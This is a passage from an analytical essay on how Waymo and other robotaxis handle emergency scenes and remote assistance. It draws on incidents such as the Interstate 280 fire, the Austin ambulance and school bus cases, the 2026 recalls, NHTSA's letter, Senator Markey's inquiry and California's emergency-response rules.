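One of the stranded vehicles, a Waymo with a single passenger, at first tried to keep driving south. Isaiah Narciso, a driver in the same queue, said it then moved onto the shoulder, apparently to get round the traffic, and later had to reverse because the cars ahead were turning back. Remote assistants tried and failed to get it out, according to TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis*. In a recording quoted in The Verge Today's *In a pinch, Waymo relies on cops and firefighters*,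 one of them told an emergency dispatcher that the police had turned everyone round but "our car is not able to turn around". A CHP officer had to take over the car.

The cause is unclear from what the assistant said. There may have been too little room to turn, the software may not have allowed driving against the traffic, or the assistant may have had no way to tell it to. But the car's earlier behaviour suggests that it had not recognised the closure. It was trying to get past the cars in front, which makes sense in an ordinary jam, but on this road the way past them presumably led towards the fire.

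The officers had devised the plan, so the human drivers did not have to invent anything either. Each only had to obey the officers and follow the car in front. But drivers did have to judge that going the wrong way on a motorway, normally one of the most dangerous things a driver can do, was right on this occasion because the order came from the police. Engineers cannot supply that judgement by reducing the penalty for wrong-way driving, because the car would then be more likely to do it everywhere. The software has to recognise that the person giving the order is entitled to give it, and apply the exception only in that case.

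This case closely resembles Waymo's example of how its vision-language model could prompt a car to turn round when a vehicle ahead is on fire. But recognising a fire would not have been enough here, because the way out was against the direction of traffic.

### The ambulance in Austin

On Sunday, March 1, 2026, a gunman killed three people and injured 15 others at Buford's, in the nightlife district of Austin, Texas. A Waymo was going to pick up a passenger nearby, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026). It began a U-turn and stopped sideways across the street with an ambulance behind it.

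A bystander's video shows an officer arriving after about 30 seconds. He scanned a code on the side of the car with his phone to contact Waymo, switched off the automated system and drove the car into a parking garage (Axios, *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo*, 2026). It took him nearly a minute to disengage the system and start driving, and Waymo says the whole episode lasted less than three minutes. The ambulance found another route. Local emergency officials said the car had not significantly hindered their response (Texas Tribune, 2026).

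Their statement deserves some weight, because city officials had little reason to play down the problem. But the outcome depended on another route being available. On a street with no alternative, the same behaviour could have delayed a patient's care by three minutes.

Pulling over to the kerb and stopping is normally the right response to an ambulance, but a car that stops halfway through a U-turn blocks the road. This car had to finish the turn or back out of it to clear the way, with a police cruiser and an ambulance close by. The video shows it creeping forward as the cruiser pulled up, so it may have been trying to clear the way, but too slowly. A human driver might have panicked and stalled there too, but an ordinary driver who kept calm could have cleared the street in a few seconds.

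### Gridlock on July 4

Robotaxis blocked San Francisco intersections on July 4, 2026, in heavy traffic after the fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge. At Lake and Arguello streets, a line of Waymos waited behind a disabled one instead of driving around it, according to a San Francisco Chronicle report relayed in SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026). The queue behind them stretched into the Presidio, a large park. Andy Nikolaeff, a resident, said human drivers were "slowly figuring out" that the Waymos weren't moving, and overtook them one by one.

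Waymo blamed "extreme traffic congestion". Congestion does make the mistake easier, because a stationary car in a jam is usually just waiting for the car ahead. The human drivers also needed some time to notice the difference. But congestion alone doesn't explain why the line formed behind a broken-down Waymo. If every car assumes that the one in front will soon move, they can all wait indefinitely behind a car that can't move. Human drivers get moving again when one loses patience and the rest follow, but cars that run the same software are more likely to keep making the same assumption.

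Passing a stationary vehicle is a trained response, which a Waymo car also uses for a double-parked van. The cars only had to detect that the vehicle ahead had broken down. Arguably even that should have been unnecessary, since Waymo presumably knew that its own car was out of action and could have alerted the other cars.

On the same evening, two Waymos drove through lit fireworks. A passenger filmed one incident from inside the car. The other car was empty and caught fire. Stopping short of the fireworks would have been enough in both cases.

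### The traffic break

In a traffic break, one or more patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across every lane so that nobody can pass, which leaves an empty stretch of road ahead where crews can clear debris. CHP officers were running one on northbound Interstate 280 near John Daly Boulevard on November 6, 2026, when a driverless Waymo came up behind them.

Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that the car edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars and then hesitated. An officer swerved into the gap to close it. CarScoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) adds that the car drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it there. After that it stayed back with the other traffic. The CHP said it had not been in contact with Waymo, so the officers had to hold the car back with their own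 vehicles.

Human drivers also meet traffic breaks for the first time. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, the motoring journalist Hogan recalls that he had never heard of one when he moved to California. He was confused, but he slowed down and stayed behind, because an officer swerving about with lights flashing probably did not want to be passed. This was the correct response, and he reached it without a previous example to go on. Hogan thinks any other driver would have done the same. That is probably too generous, since police might not need to weave across the lanes if everyone held back.

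The software was arguably more inventive than Hogan. It found a gap that the officers had not meant to leave and planned a path through it. A less flexible program would have stayed in its lane and caused no trouble. A planner that is good at finding new paths can make matters worse if it doesn't recognize why the road is blocked. CBS News reported that, before lifting its freeway ban, California wants evidence that Waymo's cars can detect and respond to emergency vehicles.

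### The recalls of November 20

Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA on November 19 and announced them the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Each covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet.

One Waymo recall concerns junctions where somebody directs traffic by hand. It follows a crash on May 8, 2026, and AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) summarises the filing's account. An officer signalled the Waymo to stop, and it stopped. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer from its sensors. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

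The car followed orders from a person in the road, which seems the harder part. It failed because its software apparently did not allow for an order remaining in force after the person who gave it disappears from view. Uber's test car in Tempe had a similar fault, because it discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions each time it changed her label. In both cases the software acted on the present scene when it needed to use information from the recent past.

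One remedy is to store the officer's order until somebody cancels it. But the car could wait forever if the officer leaves without waving it on. The software therefore also needs a time limit or help from a remote assistant, and in a large blackout many cars would ask for help at once. Hogan adds that an officer may send the car along a road it is not allowed to use.

Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September and finished on November 6, the day of the traffic break. That was about four months after the crash, whereas Waymo began updating its cars only nine days after two of them hit the same towed pickup. The difference suggests that errors in responding to hand signals are harder to fix, although Waymo was also discussing manual traffic control with NHTSA in the meantime.

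The other recall covers closed freeway lanes. Waymo reported eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, none with a collision or an injury. According to Potter, a company spokesperson had called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", which is hard to reconcile with 11 in 40 days. The dates also suggest that the problem had returned before the Burlingame incursion of November 5, so the remedy of June 2026 may have lasted less time than that incursion alone implied. Waymo has no final remedy yet. In Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, a spokesperson describes the two recalls as "standard steps" in refining the technology.

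### NHTSA's letter and the developers' answer

On July 8, 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to every developer of driverless systems about what he called "a clear pattern" of interference with first responders. The letter lists cars that had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones (NHTSA, 2026). In December 2025, a Waymo drove through a police standoff in Los Angeles while officers held a suspect at gunpoint, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*.

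Morrison wrote that emergency scenes are "not rare or extreme" edge cases and called the problem a "functional insufficiency". Engineers use this term for a system that works as its designers intended but whose design is not good enough for the task. If a fleet meets emergency scenes regularly, its developers cannot excuse failures by calling the scenes rare. They can collect examples, simulate variations and train for them, as they do for any other common event.

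NHTSA's complaint partly contradicts the critics as well. Their second premise is that some crises fall outside the software's programming and training, but NHTSA says the cars mishandle scenes that these should cover. Both could be right about different parts of the same scene. Nearly every emergency scene has flashing lights, cones or an officer in the road, and software can learn to slow down and keep clear when it detects them. The layout varies much more, and few training examples are likely to show a highway on fire with a line of cars driving back along it the wrong way.

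NHTSA said it would meet developers by the end of the month to hear their solutions, rather than asking for written replies. It also announced, in *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, that it was working on performance standards for automated vehicles and on its first major safety guidance for developers since 2017. The hand-signal update, which Waymo began to install about two months after the letter, is the most concrete response so far, but it did not end the problem. On September 14 an empty Waymo got into a slow standoff with an Austin fire engine that was trying to turn into a hotel driveway, according to AutoSpies' *Austin Waymo Forces Stand Off With Fire Truck* (2026).

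Waymo's more general answer to first responders is that it values their feedback and has trained more than 35,000 of them to deal with its cars. The training helps officers move a car once it is stuck, but doesn't prevent it from getting stuck.

### Officials and the company

Fire and police officials have become more critical over time. According to a summary by AI Directory, San Francisco's fire chief has said that Waymos now frequently block fire station exits, and city leaders complain of "backsliding" after earlier improvements. A police leader in Austin said the cars often do not respond to officers' hand signals, contrary to what Waymo had told first responders.

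Officials also object to doing Waymo's work for it. TechCrunch found at least six cases in which first responders had to take control of a Waymo and move it out of traffic during an emergency. In Dallas, a deputy constable drove one out of the way at the scene of a fatal apartment explosion, according to Guessing Headlights' *A Dallas Deputy Constable Had to Physically Drive a Leaderless Waymo*. Waymo has its own roadside assistance team, but it cannot always reach a car as quickly as an officer already beside it.

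The disagreement is partly about what to count. Fire crews remember the robotaxi that blocked their engine and have no reason to record the ones that pulled over, whereas Waymo can see both in its logs. If its fleet met emergency vehicles 1,000 times a day and obstructed one in every 10,000 encounters, it would obstruct about 36 a year. Firefighters would then be right that robotaxis keep obstructing them, even though Waymo could truthfully call its cars 99.99 per cent reliable. To settle the disagreement, Waymo would have to publish the real rate, and someone would have to measure how often human drivers obstruct emergency vehicles.

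Outside evidence has mostly been more informative about the causes of individual events than the company's first statement. "Extreme traffic congestion" does not explain a line of robotaxis behind a disabled one. Waymo's account of the blackout is better because Waymo admits in it that its own confirmation checks contributed to the delays, but it published the account only after declining to tell Axios why the cars had remained stuck for so long. The officials' evidence is strongest where a video or recording supports it, as in Austin and on Interstate 280, and weaker where they report a general impression of "backsliding" without a count.

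### Cases that went better

The largest recorded success is the Waymo cars' handling of 7,000 dark signals, which followed a rule that Waymo had programmed in advance. Some of the failures were also partial successes. The car at the traffic break gave way without touching a patrol car, and the cars in closed freeway lanes hit nobody. In Hollywood, a Waymo drove past flares into a fire scene, then made a U-turn and left after about 10 minutes, according to witnesses who spoke to a local television station quoted in The Western Journal's *Another Self-Driving Car Goes Rogue in California*. The car may have found its own way out or received a suggestion from a remote assistant.

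The same article mentions a woman who gave birth in a Waymo on her way to a hospital in San Francisco. The company said its rider support team noticed "unusual activity" in the car and alerted the emergency services. The outcome was good, but the account credits people with noticing the situation, and the driving itself may have been routine.

None of these is a clear case of software improvising well at an emergency scene. Such cases would be hard to find even if they were common, because people rarely film a robotaxi that pulls into a side street to let a fire engine through.

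### Which cases called for improvisation

The table gives the grade of improvisation, if any, that each case required. "None" means that a familiar response would have been enough for a driver who understood the scene:

| Case | A sufficient response | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Blackout, at a dark signal | Take turns, as at a four-way stop | None |
| Blackout, when nobody answered | Cross without confirmation | Justified exception to a company rule |
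| Fire on Interstate 280 | Follow the police the wrong way | Justified exception |
| Ambulance in Austin | Finish the U-turn or back out of it | New path |
| July 4 gridlock | Pass the disabled car | None |
| Traffic break | Stay behind the patrol cars | None |
| Crash on May 8 | Keep waiting for the officer | None |
| Closed freeway lanes | Stay out of them | None |

The Austin case barely qualifies, because Waymo's engineers have surely trained the software to complete a U-turn. The car's path counts as new if the crowd and emergency vehicles made the usual turn impossible. The May 8 crash is also debatable. Obeying an officer who overrides the normal right of way is an exception in principle, but Waymo had already taught its cars to do it.

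None of these cases required a new means, perhaps because an emergency scene usually has somebody in charge. The police officer or fire captain does most of the improvising, and drivers only have to understand what that person wants and keep out of the way. In Austin the officer decided where the car should go, and on Interstate 280 the officers turned a closed motorway into an escape route. A driver who comes across an accident before anyone else, as Manfred Kick did on the German motorway, has nobody to follow and needs to improvise more.

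The fire on Interstate 280 is the strongest case for the critics. The software probably had no trained response that fitted, braking did not help, and a good outcome depended on breaking a basic rule. The case also shows that understanding the scene is not always enough, since the remote assistant knew exactly what the police wanted and still could not get the car to turn round.

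## The people who help driverless cars from a distance

Remote assistance failed on Interstate 280, but robotaxi companies still depend on it when their software cannot handle a scene. This partly answers the critics, because the software does not need to improvise if a remote worker can do so instead.

Much of what the public knows about remote assistance comes from an inquiry by Edward Markey, a US senator. In February 2026 he sent questions to Waymo, Tesla, Zoox, Motional, May Mobility, Nuro and Aurora, which runs driverless lorries. The companies' replies described broadly similar systems, though several withheld details as trade secrets.

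### How a car asks for help

Suppose a fallen branch blocks a robotaxi's lane, and a man in a reflective jacket is waving drivers round it across a solid centre line. The software detects the branch and the man but cannot determine whether he has any authority. It sends a request to a pool of remote assistants, and the company's system assigns it to someone with the right training.

In nearly every case the software has to start the exchange. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, gives an unusual road closure as an example of when an Aurora lorry requests help. Tesla's passengers can ask for help too. Waymo said in its letter to Markey that its assistants don't monitor the cars for problems, and that the software sometimes requests help even when it could confidently proceed.

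The helper gets roughly the same view of the scene as the software. Zoox gives its staff the car's camera views and sound, and shows them the software's planned next move. Motional sends the view outside the car but nothing from inside the cabin. It also sends a proposed plan, which for the branch might be to wait.

The helper can answer a question, approve the plan or suggest another path. Motional describes a blocked pick-up area where the helper suggests two lane changes in a row, so the car doesn't have to wait for traffic to clear. At the fallen branch, the helper might decide that the branch is a good enough reason to cross the line, whether or not the man has any authority, and suggest a path round it.

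The software then checks the remote worker's suggestion against what its sensors detect at that moment. Waymo cites a video in which its car delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it. Waymo also says its software resolves the "vast majority" of its requests for help before anyone answers.

### Remote driving and recovery crews

California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* distinguishes remote assistance, which can include giving the car a new goal, from remote driving, in which a person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. Delay matters more in remote driving, because the driver reacts to slightly old pictures and the car may have no independent check on the result.

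Of the seven companies, only Tesla told Markey that its staff may drive cars remotely. They may do so as a last resort to move a car out of a bad position, starting from a standstill and going no faster than 10 miles an hour. Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. A specially trained employee could prompt a car stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road to creep onto the shoulder at 2 miles an hour, at fixed steering angles. By February 2026 nobody had used this tool outside training. Waymo also suggests that some Chinese companies use remote driving, but those companies are its competitors.

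If a car still can't move, somebody has to go to it. Motional and Tesla may send field staff, and police officers or firefighters have sometimes had to move Waymo's cars. A person then drives the car, but only after several minutes, and the job takes police and firefighters away from other work.

### Staffing, delays and the missing rate

Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The fleet has since grown to about 4,500 cars. About half of the assistants work in the United States and half in the Philippines. An Event Response Team, based entirely in the United States, handles collisions and talks to the police.

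Markey objected to the overseas staff partly because of the delay in sending information over a long distance. Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) compares the companies' figures, in milliseconds for a one-way trip:

| Company | Average or typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, from US centres | 150 | – |
| Waymo, from abroad | 250 | – |
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
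| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Motional, car to helper | 300 | – |
| Motional, helper to car | 80 | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 |

Tesla and Aurora supplied neither figure. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance. The extra tenth of a second when the assistant is in the Philippines probably matters little, since a Waymo car already waits "a matter of seconds" for its answer. Most of that time is presumably spent finding a free assistant, who then has to understand the scene.

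The most useful number would be how often the cars need help, and none of the seven companies disclosed it. Waymo's staffing gives a rough ceiling. Its cars were driving about 4 million miles a week, or some 24,000 miles an hour on average. If each answer took 30 seconds and all 70 assistants worked without a pause, they could give 8,400 answers an hour:

24,000 miles ÷ 8,400 answers ≈ 1 answer every 3 miles

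The real rate must be lower if answers take that long, but this calculation can't show whether it is one in 10 miles or one in 1,000. Waymo says only that requests per mile have fallen materially. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey quotes a 2021 Reuters report in which an anonymous former Waymo operator said he had to intervene about 30 times a day. That suggests heavy use, but it is one person's account of software that Waymo has since replaced.

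Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent by 2026. The company attributes the drop to better lane changes and avoidance manoeuvres. The shares alone don't show that remote interactions have become less frequent, because other kinds may have increased.

### The school bus in Austin

Shortly before 8 a.m. on January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car stopped, and its software sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out. This preliminary account comes from the National Transportation Safety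 Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hurt, and the board has not yet determined the probable cause.

The software had correctly stopped, so the error came from the person whose job was to prevent mistakes. Five human drivers at the scene also wrongly passed the stopped bus, four of them before the Waymo moved off.

Every company told Markey that its software would reject unsafe advice, and his office argues that this incident casts doubt on the promise. The promise may have been too broad. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, because the sensors provide separate evidence. Here the question concerned a fact the software was unsure of, so the software had little basis for overruling the answer. It could have treated "No" as one more piece of evidence and kept waiting while its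 cameras still suggested a stop arm, but then a false detection could keep the car waiting after a correct "No".

Markey's office also asks whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. Neither explanation seems likely. The assistant was in Michigan, and Waymo's staff without US licences work abroad. A typical delay of 150 milliseconds is far too short to explain a wrong answer about a bus that was still showing its signals when the car passed. A misread image or a hasty click seems more plausible, though the NTSB may find something else.

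Only a month earlier, Waymo had recalled its software because its cars had passed school buses. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, says the recall did not completely fix the problem and expects the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months. The NTSB is also investigating a later case, in which a Waymo passed another Austin school bus on March 25, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

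### When the connection fails

A car that loses its mobile connection can't get help from its remote helper. Waymo says its cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. Motional's cars move to a safe position, or stay in one, and then stop. Aurora says its lorries can make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, even if nobody answers.

These fallbacks should work for a single car on an ordinary street. Markey's office points out that they assume the car can reach a safe place without advice, which may be untrue in the very situation that led the car to request help. If the road ahead is on fire and traffic blocks the way back, the car may have nowhere safe to pull over.

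A power cut like the one in San Francisco can also disrupt the mobile network that links cars to their remote helpers, just as more cars need help. Cars with human drivers don't have this weakness, because the person making the decisions is in the car.

### California's rules for emergencies

California has tried to make remote staff easier for officials to reach. Its emergency-response provisions took effect on July 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. The underlying statute, which FindLaw reproduces, applies to vehicles with no human operator inside. It requires each company to run a telephone line for emergency officials and answer it within 30 seconds. Robotaxis must also have a two-way voice link so that an officer beside the car can reach a person within 30 seconds.

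Under the rule, whoever answers must be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. The last option gives that person more control than offering advice that the software can override. If the rule had applied at the time of the Interstate 280 fire, Waymo would apparently have failed to meet it, because it did not turn its car round.

Officials can also send a company an electronic order, called an emergency geofencing message, telling its cars to leave or avoid a specified area. The company has two minutes to pass the order to its fleet. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), violations can lead to the restriction or suspension of a company's permit.

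The two-minute limit applies to sending the order, and the statute sets no deadline for the last car to leave. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department changed its wording to match the statute after commenters objected that the draft demanded more. This is fair to companies whose cars are stuck in traffic, but a firefighter who sends an order still can't count on an empty street two minutes later.

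An order to leave also doesn't specify how the car should get out. It works well for keeping cars away from a fire, since they only need a different route. But a car already trapped beside the fire may have to drive the wrong way to get out, so a person or the car's own software still has to make an exception to the traffic rules.

The rules also don't help when an official has no time to call. A car travelling at 65 miles an hour covers more than half a mile in 30 seconds. At the traffic break in November 2026, blocking the Waymo with a patrol car was quicker than phoning its owner.

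### Too slow for a crash

At a Senate hearing, Markey said that Waymo's staff "may need to intervene in a split second", SlashGear's *Waymo Senate Hearing Reveals The Real People Behind Self-Driving Cars* reports. They could not do so even if Waymo wanted them to. In the earlier example of a crate falling off a lorry, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour has 28 metres, or two seconds, before it hits the crate. Suppose a remote driver in the United States is already watching through the car's cameras and can apply the brakes:

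0.15 seconds for the picture + 1.5 seconds to react + 0.15 seconds for the command = 1.8 seconds

The car travels 25 metres in that time, leaving 3 metres when it needs 12 to stop. With a delay of 0.25 seconds each way, it would have about 20 centimetres left in which to brake. An actual assistant would take longer, because nobody is watching until a request arrives. Waymo says it doesn't design its requests to help avoid collisions.

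A collision with a child in Santa Monica, California, shows how software and remote assistants usually divide the work. A Waymo travelling at 17 miles an hour braked on its own but hit a student, who reported minor injuries, according to the NTSB. A remote assistant then called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

The runaway delivery van is a closer case. On a 5 per cent slope, a van that starts rolling 5 metres in front of the robotaxi would take about five seconds to reach it. An assistant might just manage to answer in that time if the software requested help at once, but software that predicts the van will brake would not request it. The same limit applies whenever the software fails to recognise a problem and makes a wrong prediction with high confidence, and faster connections and more staff would not help in those cases.

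### What a distant person can improvise

Remote staff can suggest new paths when the car is stationary or moving slowly and its software has detected that it is stuck. For example, a helper can see that the car could use a driveway to get round an obstacle, and suggest that route. The software then works out the exact movement, and the car waits for a gap in traffic. This is probably the most common way remote staff help a car improvise, though many of their suggestions will be routine.

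Remote helpers can also supply some justified exceptions to the software's rules. A person is better placed than the software to judge whether someone waving a car onto the pavement is a police officer or a delivery driver. But that judgement is useful only if the software will act on it. Letting helpers override more rules makes it easier for a car to escape a fire, but it also means a mistaken "No" can do more harm. California's requirement that cars move as officials direct should push companies towards allowing more exceptions, at least when an official gives the order.

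Remote assistants mostly cannot make a car do something new. Manfred Kick's rescue on the German motorway depended on deliberate contact at speed, and software that refuses unsafe paths would presumably reject it. Assistants have more room to improvise at low speed. If someone were lying injured in the road, an assistant might keep a stopped robotaxi where it was to shield them from traffic. The assistant would need only the power to immobilise the car, which California now requires, but would have to think of using it that way.

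Motional trains its software on paths that its staff have reviewed, so that the cars need less help later. A path that a helper improvised once may then become a trained response for the whole fleet.

### Whose ability counts

When Senator Edward J. Markey published his findings, he said that "human workers still play a critical role" in the technology (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). He argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. On this view, if a car gets past a blocked road on a person's advice, that is evidence only that the person can solve the problem.

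Others see asking for help as part of handling a situation well. The newsletter Changing Lanes describes remote assistance as neither new nor particularly interesting. The industry's definition of a Level 4 system allows for it, and even Koopman accepts it if companies do it safely. Human experts get help too, as the crew of flight 232 did from an off-duty pilot.

Both views are reasonable because they answer different questions. A passenger wants to know whether the whole service, including its staff, gets people home safely, so the help should count for that purpose. The critics' claim is about the software. If the software detects that it is stuck, stops safely and sends a useful question to a person, it has done part of the job, but the person who thinks of the way out has done the improvising. The comparison with flight 232 is also limited because the off-duty pilot, unlike a remote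 helper, was on board and had only one aircraft to save.

The companies could show how much of the work their staff do. Markey asked them how often their cars request help and in what proportion of cases a person's input changes the car's plan, but no company has disclosed either figure. Waymo answered that the number of requests is "not material" because the software resolves most of them by itself. That is a fair objection to the first figure but not to the second, which leaves out the requests that the software resolved alone.
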